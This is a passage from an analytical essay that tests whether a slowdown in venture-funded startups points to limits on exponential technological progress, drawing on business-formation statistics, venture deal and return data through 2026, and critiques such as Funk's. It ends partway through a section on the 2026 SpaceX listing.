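# Does a slowdown in venture-funded startups signal limits to exponential technological progress?

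## The argument and the terms it uses

Venture capital is money that funds invest in young private companies in exchange for shares, hoping that a few very large successes will make up for many failures. Google and Amazon both raised it early on, and many people treat the success of startups as a guide to the progress of technology. Since at least 2016, investors and commentators have argued that startups are growing more slowly because earlier companies have already taken the easy markets. Some also conclude that technological progress, which people often describe as exponential, is levelling off.

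In April 2020, Luttig argued in *When Tailwinds Vanish* that internet startups would now have to fight for growth that the market had once provided. Within days, Steigerwald (2020) reported in a newsletter note, also titled *When Tailwinds Vanish*, that many prominent investors approved of the essay. The analyst Ben Thompson had made a similar argument that January in Stratechery's *The End of the Beginning*, writing that the era of new challengers every year was over. Yet US startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 44% more than in all of 2021, the previous record year, according to the *Venture Monitor* from the industry's trade association, NVCA (2026). Whether this record refutes the essays depends on what venture funding measures and what the essayists meant by growth.

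### How a venture fund works

Venture firms mostly invest other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds, known as limited partners, commit money to a fund that typically lasts ten years. According to Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021) in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, the firm calls in this money over three to five years as it finds companies to back. It then helps run those companies until an exit, the sale or stock-market listing through which investors turn their shares into cash. They write that successful exits usually come seven to ten years after the investment. The firm pays the proceeds to the limited partners instead of reinvesting them in more startups, and the limited partners decide whether to commit to its next fund.

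That timetable has become tight. NVCA (2026) reports in its *2026 Yearbook* that venture-backed companies that listed in 2025 took a median of 7.85 years, a record, to go from first financing (a company's first round of venture money) to listing. If a fund provides the first financing for such a company in the fund's fourth year, it will still hold the shares after its tenth. Managers then extend the fund's life, and the limited partners have less cash to commit elsewhere while they wait. A shortage of exits today can therefore become a shortage of venture money some years later, regardless of technical progress in the meantime.

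Startups raise money in rounds so that investors can test a project before funding it in full. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives the example of a project that costs $110 to bring to market and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, but is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is $100, which is less than its cost, so nobody should fund it. Now suppose a test comes out well one time in ten, and a good result raises the chance of success to 10%. The overall chance is still 1% (10% of 10%), but the investor now spends the $110 only after a good result, when the expected profit is $1,000 minus $110, or $890. Since a good result happens one time in ten, the option to continue is worth $89 before the test, and any test that costs less than that makes the project worth starting. An early round pays for the test, and later rounds pay to expand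 the companies that pass.

Kerr and colleagues looked at US startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009, and estimated that about 55% ended at a loss for their venture investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and that small group produced about half of the gross return across all the startups. Google is the famous example. The venture firm Sequoia invested $12.5 million in 1999, when Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated search and other investors had turned Google down. Sequoia's stake was worth more than $4 billion by the time it was sold in 2005, or 320 times what the firm had paid.

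Nobody seems able to pick these companies reliably in advance. At one successful venture firm that opened its records to Kerr and colleagues, the correlation between the partners' first scores for a startup and its eventual return was 0.1. Results also differ widely between funds. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026) gives figures from Carta, a company that keeps ownership records for startups and funds. Among funds of the 2019 vintage, meaning those that began investing in 2019, the fund at the 90th percentile stood at 3.01 times the money paid in, counting shares it had yet to sell, compared with 1.9 times at the 75th percentile.

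A fund therefore needs companies that could become enormous within about ten years, preferably ones it can test cheaply. Information technology has suited that need well, unlike renewable energy production, where a company must build a large plant before anyone knows whether it will be profitable. Kerr and colleagues report that venture investors largely gave up on renewable energy production after a brief enthusiasm. The ideal target is an easy market, meaning a large unmet demand that a new company can reach with little capital and without displacing a strong rival. If such markets are disappearing, funds have to worry about finding the next 6%.

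### Three meanings of startup growth

Someone who says that startup growth has slowed may be talking about how many startups there are, how much money they raise, or how fast each one's revenue grows.

Startup formation is the number of new companies in a period. Colvin (2016), in *The Surprising Slowdown in Startups*, used growth in this sense when he wrote that US startups were not increasing, contrary to what most people assumed. A companion piece in Fortune (2016) dated the decline to 2000 and described "unicorns" such as Uber and Airbnb (private companies valued at $1 billion or more) as exceptions. But fewer than 0.5% of the companies founded in the US each year receive venture capital, according to research that Janeway and colleagues cite, so the total could fall because fewer people open shops, with no change among venture-funded companies. It therefore matters whether a figure for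 startup formation counts companies founded or companies receiving their first funding.

The total money raised can rise while the number of startups stays flat, because a few rounds are so large. In 2025, by NVCA's count, 487 megadeals (venture rounds of $100 million or more) made up 3.2% of US deals and 67% of the money. The other deals averaged $7.1 million. Chittum (2026), in *Series A funding has skyrocketed in 2026. Founders aren’t getting more chances*, reported the same pattern for Series A, the round that usually follows a startup's small seed financing.

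Luttig was writing about revenue. He complained that internet companies would have to spend more on sales, marketing and operations to win customers who once arrived unprompted. Revenue growth and fundraising can even move in opposite directions, since a company that has to spend more to win customers needs more capital to grow at the same pace. The 2020 essays are therefore compatible with the 2026 record, because US startups can raise more money than ever while a typical internet startup finds it harder to grow than its predecessors did.

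### Exponential growth and saturation

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each equal period, so it always takes the same time to double. A startup with $1 million in revenue that doubles every year has $32 million after five years and just over $1 billion after ten. Half of that final figure is added in the tenth year. A quantity that grows 7% a year doubles about every ten years.

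Fast growth is not necessarily exponential. A company that adds $100 million in revenue every year is growing quickly, but its percentage growth falls each year. Cohen (2022), in *The Elephant in the room*, makes this complaint about how journalists describe startups, and argues that even Facebook and Slack did not grow exponentially. A fall in one company's percentage growth is thus weak evidence that something larger has stopped growing exponentially, because the company's own growth may never have been exponential.

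Saturation is the slowing of growth as a quantity nears a ceiling, such as the number of people who can own a smartphone. It is usually modeled with the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, looks exponential at first and flattens near the top. If *y* is the share of the ceiling reached and *k* is the initial growth rate, then the speed of growth is *ky*(1 − *y*), compared with *ky* for an exponential. Cook (2020) explains in *Exponential growth vs logistic growth* that while *y* is tiny, 1 − *y* is almost 1, so the extra factor makes hardly any difference. In Cook's example both curves start at 0.001 with *k* at 0.1. At time 30 both are close to 0.02. At time 50 the exponential has reached about 0.15 and the logistic curve 0.13, a gap that noise in real data could easily hide. By time 80 the logistic curve is at three quarters of its ceiling, and the exponential is at three times that ceiling.

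### The four premises

Assembled from the people who have made parts of it, the argument runs as follows.

1. The growth of venture-funded startups has slowed.
2. The cause is that easy markets are running out, not a shortage of money or a change in industry structure.
3. Saturation in those markets carries over to technology as a whole.
4. Technological progress depends on venture-funded startups, or moves with them.

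The argument's conclusion is that exponential progress is nearing its limits and that people should expect transformative technologies to arrive later. Transformative technologies are those that change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Premise 1 is a factual claim, and whether it is true may depend on which of the three kinds of growth it refers to. An advocate also has to use the same kind throughout the argument. It would be cheating to establish premise 1 with the number of new firms and then, under premise 2, explain it by the difficulty of finding customers for software.

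The economics writer Noah Smith states Premise 2, which is about a cause, in full in Noahpinion's *Some thoughts on the future of the tech industry*. He writes that the internet is mostly built, so a new software company must now take its customers from an older one.

Premise 3 generalizes from some markets to all of technology, and several writers who make the first half of the argument don't generalize this way. Smith writes that progress continues. Thompson thinks the impact of technology is only getting started, even if few new companies will challenge the giants. A person can agree with both of them about startups and still expect no slowdown in technology.

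Premise 4 has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, startups produce much of the progress, so fewer good startups mean less progress. In the weak version, startups only indicate progress, because whatever slows technology also slows startups, and startups are easier to observe. A 2021 essay in American Affairs connects startups and technology in this way. It begins with low returns on venture investments, compares recent startups unfavourably with those of earlier decades, and looks for the reasons in the state of technological innovation.

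The argument needs all four premises. Without premise 1, there is no slowdown to explain. If premise 2 is false, the slowdown is evidence about interest rates or competition between firms, not about limits. If premise 3 is false, the saturation is confined to a group of internet markets. Without premise 4, progress could continue in large companies, universities and government laboratories whatever happens to startups. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%.

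The conclusion could still be true even if a premise is false. Exponential progress might be near its limits for reasons unrelated to startups, and other evidence bears on that directly, such as research productivity (the rate of improvement in a technology or an economy divided by the research effort spent on it). Pointing out that no exponential lasts forever does little to support the argument, because nearly everyone already accepts that. People disagree about whether the limit is close and whether the condition of startups shows that it is.

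### Two rival readings of a slowdown

Both of the main alternatives accept that startups can slow down and reject the explanation in premise 2.

On one reading, the slowdown is part of an investment cycle, in which valuations, interest rates and investors' expectations drive funding up and down. Venture capital has a long history of such cycles. Janeway and colleagues list booms in electronics in the 1960s, personal computers and biotechnology in the 1980s, and internet companies between 1997 and 2000.

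The other reading is that the slowdown is a shakeout, a sharp fall in the number of firms in a young industry after an early rush of entry. Many companies try different versions of a new product, buyers settle on one design, and most of the companies that chose another design leave the industry. Economists have found this pattern in industries that grew up before organised venture capital existed, so it can happen without investors losing confidence. Thompson compares the startups to American car makers, most of which disappeared long before the car had finished changing the country.

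These readings lead to different expectations. After the low point of an investment cycle, funding and the number of new firms should recover once valuations rise or interest rates fall, even if the available markets haven't grown. After a shakeout, the number of firms stays low, but the product keeps improving and its sales can keep growing for decades. Under saturation, sales flatten, and the surviving companies grow mainly by taking customers from one another. Two or all three can happen in an industry at once, and a fall in the number of startups is not enough to tell them apart.

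## Whether fewer startups are being founded and funded

Premise 1, that the growth of venture-funded startups has slowed, gets much of its appeal from research on the far larger group of all new companies, including restaurants and plumbing firms. The two groups can move in opposite directions, as they did in the late 1990s, when venture funding boomed while new firms made up a shrinking share of American business.

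### All new American firms

The best-known research on new businesses of all kinds is by the economists Ryan Decker, John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda, who used Census Bureau records covering nearly all private US businesses with employees. In *The Role of Entrepreneurship in US Job Creation and Economic Dynamism* (2014), they reported that their main measure, the startup rate (the share of all firms less than a year old), averaged about 12% in the late 1980s and 10.6% just before the 2008 recession, then fell below 8% during the recession. Young firms' share of US employment fell by almost 30% over roughly thirty years.

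The US startup rate fell partly for reasons that have little to do with technology. Until the recession, roughly the same number of firms opened each year while the total number of firms grew, so the rate fell even though the number of startups didn't. Much of the early decline was also in retail, where national chains replaced independent shops. A chain's new branch belongs to an existing firm, so it doesn't count as a startup.

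The decline after 2000 is more relevant to premise 1. *Where Has All the Skewness Gone?* (2016), by the same four economists, examines the fastest-growing firms, which are mostly young and create a large share of new jobs. It ranks firms by job growth and compares the gap between the 90th percentile and the median with the gap between the median and the 10th percentile. In 1999 the upper gap was 16% larger than the lower one, because a minority of firms were growing very fast. By 2007 it was only 4% larger, and it was still shrinking in 2011, when the data ended. Young firms had become fewer and less likely to grow fast. High-tech industries, where business formation had been strong in the 1990s, were part of the decline. The Fortune writers who dated the startup slowdown to 2000 were right about this group.

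Economists have offered several explanations for the long fall in the startup rate. Fatih Karahan, Benjamin Pugsley and Ayşegül Şahin, in *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit*, attribute about two thirds of it to slower growth of the labor force. When the labor force grows quickly, existing firms don't hire all the new workers, and new firms open to employ the rest. As the baby boomers finished entering the workforce, there was less need for new firms. This explanation fits the gradual decline since about 1980 better than it fits the loss of fast-growing firms after 2000.

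In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), Decker and colleagues tested whether workers were moving between firms less because the firms' fortunes had become more alike, or because firms responded less when their fortunes changed. They found that differences in productivity shocks had widened, but a firm that became more productive hired fewer extra workers than a similar firm would have in earlier decades. Something, such as higher hiring costs or stronger market power, was holding back expansion. The findings don't rule out a shortage of good markets, but firms' productivity was still diverging, which one would not expect if they had all run out of new things to do.

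### Weighting new firms by their prospects

Counting every new firm equally is a poor way to measure how many are likely to become very successful. Jorge Guzman and Scott Stern's *The State of American Entrepreneurship* (2020) tries to correct for this using business registration records from 32 US states for 1988 to 2014. It looks at features visible when a company registers or soon afterwards, such as whether it is a corporation, whether it registers in Delaware (as companies that plan to raise venture capital often do), what kind of name it has and whether it quickly obtains a patent or trademark. It then uses older companies, whose outcomes were known, to estimate how strongly each feature predicts a stock-market listing or a large acquisition within six years. Applying those estimates to every new company and adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of such successes among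 the companies founded each year.

A drop in the number of new firms can overstate the loss of likely successes if firms aren't weighted by their chance of succeeding. Suppose a state registers 10,000 ordinary businesses, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a big success, and 100 technology companies, each with a 2% chance. The ordinary businesses contribute one expected success and the technology companies contribute two. If 3,000 of the ordinary businesses disappear, the number of new firms falls by about 30%, but the expected number of successes falls by only 10%.

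On this measure, Guzman and Stern found no long decline. Expected successes rose steeply in the late 1990s, fell after the dot-com crash and later recovered, following the economy and the capital markets. Decker and colleagues also found a drop after 2000, but the two groups disagree about whether it was part of a lasting decline. Guzman and Stern's data include more of the recovery.

Guzman and Stern's method assumes that a Delaware registration or an early patent means the same thing in 2014 as it did in 1990. If more founders have learned to register the way investors like, the method overrates newer companies. Guzman and Stern also found that companies founded after the late 1990s succeeded less often than their features predicted. So there were still plenty of promising foundings, but fewer of them turned into big companies. That result could support the case for saturation, but it could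 also reflect a weaker market for listings and acquisitions, which are the outcomes Guzman and Stern count as success.

### The surge in applications since 2020

The long decline in foundings seemed to reverse during the pandemic. The Census Bureau counts business applications from requests for an employer identification number, which a business needs for tax purposes. Americans filed an average of 425,000 applications a month in 2022 and 483,000 a month in the first four months of 2026 (Finney, 2026, *Census Bureau Business Formation Statistics*). Applications totaled 534,947 in September 2026 (Census Bureau, 2026, *Business Formation Statistics*) and fell to 501,609 in October (Nordqvist, 2026, *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*).

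Most applicants never hire anyone, however. The bureau projected that 27,867 of October's applications, or 5.6%, would lead to a business with a payroll within a year. The average share since 2005 is 10.2%, according to Finder, a consumer finance site. At that rate, October's applications would have produced about 51,000 employers. The projection was 31,434 in November 2025, when the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2025) recorded 535,041 applications. Since then, the projected number of employers has fallen by 11% and applications by 6%, though a comparison of two months can't establish a trend.

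The Census Bureau publishes a narrower series that counts only business applications especially likely to lead to hiring. Starting with the January 2026 release, it excluded applications linked to internet sales and revised the past figures to match, so figures from this series quoted in older articles are not comparable with current ones.

Even so, Decker and Haltiwanger's *Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic* (2023) found that the regions and industries with the most new applications during the surge later had more new employers as well, including in high-tech industries. This is good evidence that foundings rose in the early 2020s, but weaker evidence about 2026, when a much smaller share of applicants are expected to hire.

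*Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) suggests that AI may be the reason so many people are applying, while noting that almost none of the applicants plan to hire. The timing only partly fits, because applications jumped in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. *Starting Up AI* (2024), a Census Bureau study by Emin Dinlersoz, Can Dogan and Nikolas Zolas, found that applications for AI-related businesses had been rising since 2012 and jumped in 2023. But that is a count of people founding AI companies, and it doesn't show whether AI tools lead more people to found a bakery or an online shop. Testing that would require a comparison between founders who had access to the tools and similar people who did not.

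### Venture-funded companies

First financings are a better measure of venture-funded startup formation than foundings, because a company enters the data only when it raises money. The table gives the deal values and counts that NVCA publishes with the data company PitchBook. The first financings up to 2025 come from Stanford's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, which also uses PitchBook's data. The 2025 figure for first financings is a projection from the year's first nine months.

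| Year | US deal value ($ billion) | Deals | First financings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 83.7 | 11,338 | 3,548 |
| 2017 | 93.7 | 12,124 | 3,678 |
| 2018 | 149.7 | 12,943 | 3,634 |
| 2019 | 156.3 | 14,023 | 3,911 |
| 2020 | 176.1 | 14,221 | 4,008 |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 19,699 | 5,722 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 18,303 | 5,392 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 15,475 | 4,674 |
| 2024 | 215.2 | 15,407 | 4,679 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 16,348 | 5,539 |
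| 2026, first half | 412.7 | 9,646 | 5,674 |

The number of deals rose every year from 2016 to 2021, fell 22% by 2024 as interest rates rose, and has since recovered. NVCA estimates 5,012 deals for the third quarter of 2026, which brings the total for the first nine months to 14,658. That is an annual pace of about 19,500, close to the 2021 total. Even at the low point in 2024, there were a third more deals than in 2016, when Fortune's writers worried that startups were disappearing.

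The number of companies entering the venture market hardly changed in the years before 2021. There were 3,939 first financings in 2015 and 4,008 in 2020. The total number of deals kept growing because more of them were later rounds for companies that already had investors. Luttig could have cited the lack of growth in first financings when he wrote in 2020 that internet startups had lost their tailwinds.

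#### How solid is the record of 2026?

NVCA estimates that 5,674 US companies raised their first venture round in the first half of 2026, which puts the year on course for more than 10,000, easily a record. But that would make first financings 59% of all deals, up from about 30% in 2024 and 34% in 2025, and would mean that the number of later rounds fell by about a quarter from its 2025 pace during a boom. It seems at least as likely that PitchBook changed how it estimates or classifies first rounds. If first financings had stayed at 34% of deals, the annual pace would be about 6,500, still more than in 2021.

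That calculation also relies on the total of 9,646 deals, which is itself partly an estimate. Small rounds often come to light months after they close, so PitchBook adds an allowance for deals it expects to find later. NVCA reports 3,258 AI deals in the half-year, or 43.2% of all deals, which implies about 7,540 recorded deals. The other 2,100 or so, more than a fifth of the total, are the allowance. If PitchBook doesn't find those deals, 2026 is an ordinary year for deal numbers.

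The same problem affects 2025. In its yearbook, NVCA counted 15,352 deals and called the year basically flat, with growth of less than 1%. The later count of 16,348 is 6% higher than the 2024 total in the same series, so NVCA publications can be cited to show either that deals stagnated in 2025 or that they rose.

PitchBook also defines deals broadly. It includes investments by individuals and corporations, and it classes many small share sales as seed rounds from a regulatory filing alone, even when the investors are unknown. A first financing can be a modest check from an acquaintance of the founder. The counts are therefore a reasonable guide to how many people are trying to build a fundable company, but they poorly reflect how many startups venture firms expect to become the next Google.

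NVCA attributes part of the activity to AI, which has made software cheaper to build. Coding tools speed up the work, and a startup can build its product on an existing AI model instead of training its own. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan adds in the same report that more founders without a technical background are starting companies. If they are right, it now costs less to test a startup's idea, which is what an early round pays for, and investors should be willing to fund more of these tests. Neither NVCA nor Chambless measures how many of the new companies exist because of these tools.

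#### Where the money went

Total deal value gives a very different picture from deal counts. It reached $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the $215.2 billion for all of 2024. Excluding megadeals helps show how a typical startup fared.

According to NVCA, rounds under $100 million made up 43.8% of deal value in 2024, 33.1% in 2025 and 12.5% in the first half of 2026. Multiplied by total deal value, those shares come to about $94 billion, $106 billion and $51 billion, and doubling the half-year figure gives about $103 billion for all of 2026. Funding outside megadeals (rounds of $100 million or more) therefore rose by about 12% in 2025 and has been roughly flat since, while total deal value rose sharply. NVCA's yearbook describes the 2025 amount as comparable to 2019 or early 2020, but US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025, so the same sum now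 pays for fewer engineers.

Megadeal money is also concentrated in a few companies. Five companies received $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly half of all money invested in the half-year. In the second quarter, seven rounds of $1 billion or more raised another $87.2 billion. The AI company Anthropic received $65 billion of this, including $15 billion that investors had promised earlier. NVCA also estimates that about 30% of the AI capital in 2025 was circular, meaning large cloud companies invested in AI developers that are also their customers. The totals therefore overstate how much new money outside investors put at risk.

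AI companies took 86% of US deal value in the first half of 2026, up from about 15% in 2016. Subtracting them leaves $118 billion for all other startups in 2019, $237 billion in 2021 and $110 billion in 2025. By this measure, non-AI funding has more than halved since its 2021 peak and is lower than before the pandemic.

This looks like the best venture-funding evidence for premise 1, but PitchBook defines AI companies broadly. It includes the payments company Stripe, the note-taking company Notion and the betting market Polymarket. As more startups add AI features, the non-AI category shrinks even if the same kinds of companies are raising the same amount of money. The split by round size is more reliable, because adding AI features doesn't turn a $7 million round into a megadeal, and it shows a flat market rather than a collapsing one.

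### The reported 23% fall in global deals

In October 2026 several reports seemed to contradict the recovery in US deal counts. The headline of Dominguez (2026), *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, combines a record amount of funding with a steep fall in deals, but the two numbers seem to cover different periods. According to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on figures from the data company CB Insights, global funding was $698.3 billion from January to September. Over the same period, the number of deals fell 18.1% from a year earlier, to just under 23,500. The 23.2% fall was for the third quarter alone.

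Late reporting probably explains some of the fall. The accounting firm KPMG also publishes global deal counts every quarter, and KPMG (2025) first put the count for the third quarter of 2025 at 7,579. Three months later the firm had raised it by 24%, to 9,434, according to InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*. Comparing a new count with an older, completed one will therefore almost always show a decline. For example, KPMG (2026) initially reported 8,440 deals for the second quarter of 2026, which is 11% more than the first figure for the third quarter of 2025 but 11% fewer than the revised one.

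If CB Insights' counts grow after publication as much as KPMG's did, the 23% fall in the third quarter would shrink to about 4%. It is unclear whether they will. Late reporting is less likely to explain the fall in the first half of the year, which Kommersant's figures imply was roughly 16%, because those counts had had at least three months to grow by the time of the report. CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) shows that global deals had also fallen by 17% in 2025, even as funding rose by 47%. *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026), also from CB Insights, puts the number of active investors worldwide at 9,999 in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since 2020. It seems likely that the number of deals worldwide has really fallen, though probably by less than 23%.

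The US count held up at the same time partly because PitchBook adds an allowance for deals it has not yet found, which raises the count by more than a quarter. The count looks strong with this allowance but flat without it, since the US recorded about 7,540 deals in the first half of 2026, close to half of the yearbook's total for 2025. The rest of the gap must come from other countries or from differences in what the two companies count as a deal. How much each contributes is hard to tell because Kommersant gives no separate US figure.

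### The versions of premise 1 that hold

The startup rate among all US firms did fall from about 1980 until the years after the 2008 recession. This decline is weak evidence for premise 2, because demography and chain stores account for a large part of it and very few of those firms had anything to do with venture capital.

Two narrower versions of the claim support the argument better. Fast-growing young firms became rarer between 2000 and at least 2011, in high-tech industries as well as others, although Guzman and Stern's measure suggests that the founding of promising firms recovered. The number of US companies raising a first venture round barely grew between 2015 and 2020. When the essays of 2020 were written, it was reasonable to expect this plateau to last.

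According to NVCA, first financings jumped in 2021, fell by 18% over the next two years and were close to their old peak again by the end of 2025. The claim that fewer US startups are getting funded is probably false for 2026, even if we heavily discount the estimated deals. Outside the megadeals, however, US startups as a group are raising about as many dollars as they did in 2019 and dividing them among more companies.

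## What venture funds have earned, and what their returns measure

Counting startups doesn't show whether they became valuable, so people who think startups have slowed often point to the returns of venture funds, which were very high in the 1990s and have been less impressive since. Jeffrey Funk, a technology researcher who wrote the 2021 American Affairs essay, takes the decline as a sign that innovation is less profitable than it used to be. But a fund can look excellent on one measure of return and mediocre on another.

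### Measuring one fund

Suppose the limited partners pay $100 million into a fund on its first day. The fund pays out $80 million at the end of year 5, when it sells its most promising company, and $130 million at the end of year 10, when it sells everything else.

The simplest measure is cash paid out per dollar paid in, which ends at 2.1 for this fund. This measure ignores time, so it would still be 2.1 if the limited partners had waited thirty years for their money.

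The internal rate of return does account for time. It is the yearly growth rate at which the money paid in would have produced these payouts. For this fund it is about 10%, because at that rate $50 million grows to about $80 million in five years and the other $50 million grows to about $130 million in ten.

Neither number shows whether the limited partners would have done better in the stock market. The public market equivalent does, by comparing the fund with the same money invested in listed shares on the same dates. If shares return 8% a year, $100 million invested in them grows to $216 million by the end of year 10. If the limited partners put the fund's first payout of $80 million into shares, it grows to $118 million by then, and the final payout of $130 million brings their total to $248 million. Dividing 248 by 216 gives 1.15, so the fund left them with 15% more than shares would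 have. If shares return 12% a year instead, the ratio is 0.87, so the fund left them with 13% less.

Until a fund sells its holdings, part of its return is an estimate. Suppose that at the end of year 4 a new investor pays $50 million for 5% of the fund's most promising company. That price implies the whole company is worth $1 billion, so the fund values its own 20% stake at $200 million. With $50 million of other holdings, the fund is now worth 2.5 times the money paid in and has an internal rate of return of 26%, although it has paid out nothing. A year later the company sells for $400 million, and the fund receives $80 million. Real valuations can mislead in the same way. NVCA warns that a round's headline valuation is usually the highest price in it, and that many of the round's investors paid less.

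Most of what venture funds own is in this uncertain state. The US venture funds tracked by the investment adviser Cambridge Associates had holdings worth $764 billion at the end of 2025, and only about 6% of that was in listed companies, whose shares have a market price (Sample, Carneal and Slotsky, 2026, *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary*).

### Returns by vintage

In *Private Equity Performance* (2014), Robert Harris, Tim Jenkinson and Steven Kaplan grouped funds by the year they began and compared each group's returns with those of listed shares. They found that the average US venture fund started in the 1990s beat the stock market, while the average one started in the 2000s trailed it. Funds that began in the mid-1990s had the best timing because they bought before the internet boom and could sell during it.

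Funds that began in 1999 had the worst returns. According to Cambridge Associates' *Are Venture Returns About to Cycle?*, written after the 2021 boom, these funds as a group had still not returned their investors' money more than twenty years later. Yet 1999 was also the best calendar year venture investors have ever had, because older funds were selling their companies or marking them up at boom prices, while new funds were buying at those prices.

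Fortune's *Most venture capital funds lose money* (2011) reported that the typical venture fund started in the 2000s had lost money for its limited partners. The return needed to rank in the top quarter was no higher than 5.59% a year for funds started in any year of that decade. But 2011 was early to judge them, because many still held most of their companies. By the end of 2014, venture funds as a group had beaten the S&P 500 index of large US companies over the previous 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 years, according to Fortune's *Chart of the day venture capital outperformed the stock market* (2015). The two reports also measure different things, because a few very successful funds can raise the group's return without improving the typical fund's.

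The newest figures come from Cambridge Associates' *US Venture Capital Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026). The table shows yearly returns after fees for all US venture funds in the firm's database, and what the same cash flows would have earned in the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, and in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller US companies.

| Period ending March 31, 2026 | Venture funds (%) | Nasdaq equivalent (%) | Russell 2000 equivalent (%) |
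|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26.1 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| 3 years | 11.0 | 21.5 | 13.0 |
| 5 years | 7.4 | 11.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 years | 16.0 | 17.2 | 9.9 |
| 15 years | 15.6 | 15.8 | 9.1 |
| 20 years | 13.0 | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| 25 years | 9.0 | 12.1 | 9.0 |

Over 10 to 20 years, venture funds easily beat small-company stocks and roughly matched the Nasdaq. That is respectable, but limited partners who lock up their money for a decade usually hope to beat an index fund. The 25-year figure is worse because its period starts in March 2001, so it leaves out the payouts of the 1990s and counts the still inflated holdings of that date as money invested. At the end of 2025 it was 8.1%, compared with 9.9% for the index equivalent, whereas Fortune had reported that venture beat the S&P 500 over the 25 years to 2014.

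The 10-year and 15-year returns depend heavily on the vintages of the 2010s, which have done much better than the 2000s vintages did in early assessments and have started to pay out cash. Sample and colleagues report that 13 vintages, almost all from 2011 to 2022, supplied 92% of the cash funds paid out in 2025, and the 2014 vintage paid the most.

#### The 2021 vintage

Funds that began in 2021 bought at prices that now look extreme. Cambridge Associates valued US venture investments at 1.8 times their cost at the end of 2016 and 3.3 times at the end of 2021. That rise helped produce a return of 29.5% a year over the five years to about the end of 2021, compared with 7.4% a year over the five years to March 2026.

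AngelList's *Fund Benchmarks* (2026) had called the 2021, 2022 and 2023 vintages the weakest in a generation. The median fund in each gained value on paper in the first half of 2026, but cash payouts barely moved, and limited partners have received very little money. Sample and colleagues report that the 2021 vintage gained 19% in 2025, also mostly on paper.

Investors trade some shares in private startups with each other, typically below the price of the company's last funding round. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that companies that last raised money in 2021 trade on the platform Forge at a median of 59.1% below that price. For companies that last raised in 2025, the discount is 4.7%. Dina concludes that buyers are pricing the year of the last round and not the business, which seems too strong. Companies that have grown well since 2021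 have mostly raised money again and left the 2021 group, so the ones that remain are probably weaker businesses. For the same reason, the 59.1% discount doesn't measure how far all the companies that raised in 2021 have fallen in value.

The shortage of cash payouts is clearer. US venture funds last paid limited partners more than they called from them in 2021. In 2025 they called $61 billion and paid out $42 billion. Stanford puts the net outflow from limited partners since 2022 at $169 billion.

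### Funk's case against recent startups

Funk argues that low returns reflect weak companies. *The Crisis of Venture Capital* (American Affairs, 2021) examined 73 unicorns founded after 2003 that had published their accounts. Only six of the 73 made a profit in 2019, though 45 were more than ten years old, and older unicorns were no closer to profit than younger ones. Funk compared them with 24 highly successful startups of the late twentieth century, including Microsoft, Cisco and Google. Of those 24, 22 were profitable by year ten. His later essay in the same journal, *Why Are Start-Ups Losing So Much Money?*, found that about 85% of the American unicorns that had gone public were still unprofitable in 2023.

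Profit matters to Funk because it shows that customers will pay more for a product than it costs to make. He thinks recent startups lose money because they either use little new technology or use technology that is improving too slowly to reach a mass market. His example of the first kind is Uber, which relies on the same cars, drivers and roads as a taxi company and has automated only the dispatcher. His examples of the second kind include virtual reality headsets and delivery drones. If he is right, low venture returns are evidence about technology as well as investors, as premise 4 requires.

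His comparison favors the older companies, however. He chose them because they became giants, whereas investors only expected the 73 unicorns to do well. A fairer test compares all the companies that listed in one period with all those that listed in another. Funk cites such figures from Jay Ritter of the University of Florida. They also show a decline, with the share of startups that were profitable when they listed falling from about 80% in the early 1980s to 22% in 2021.

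One reply is that companies now stay private longer. Brotman (2026), a venture investor, argues that private markets are replacing the traditional route to a stock-market listing. A startup that can raise billions privately has less need to show a profit early, and can spend on growth for longer. This explains delayed exits and payouts well, but is a weaker explanation for losses at companies that listed years ago, which make up Funk's 85%.

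Funk also wrote in Mind Matters' *Today's Startups Are Doing Much Worse Than Those of the Past*, published in March 2025, that no company founded after Facebook in 2004 had spent more than two years among the 100 most valuable. But his own table shows that 14 of the 23 older successes took at least 15 years to reach the top 100, including Apple (28 years) and Nvidia (24). His 2021 essay, with a slightly different list, put 16 of 24 there within 15 years. A startup founded in 2012 could be on Apple's schedule and still be far from the top 100. Funk concedes he can't dispute this point but still thinks there has been a slowdown.

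The other common reply is that a few winners dominate the total, so the number of unprofitable unicorns doesn't matter. Funk answers that most investors can't identify the best funds in advance and will earn roughly the average return, which should be well above the stock market's to compensate for the risk. That average already includes the winners and is still mediocre. His argument seems right as a criticism of venture capital as an investment, but it is less convincing as a claim about technology, because a single company can matter more than hundreds of failures.

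### The listings of 2026

Two very large listings have since tested these arguments. SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, went public in June 2026 at a value of $1.7 trillion. NVCA writes that this was more than all US venture exits of the past decade combined, but its own yearly figures for 2016 to 2025 add up to $2.6 trillion, so SpaceX was worth about two thirds of the total.

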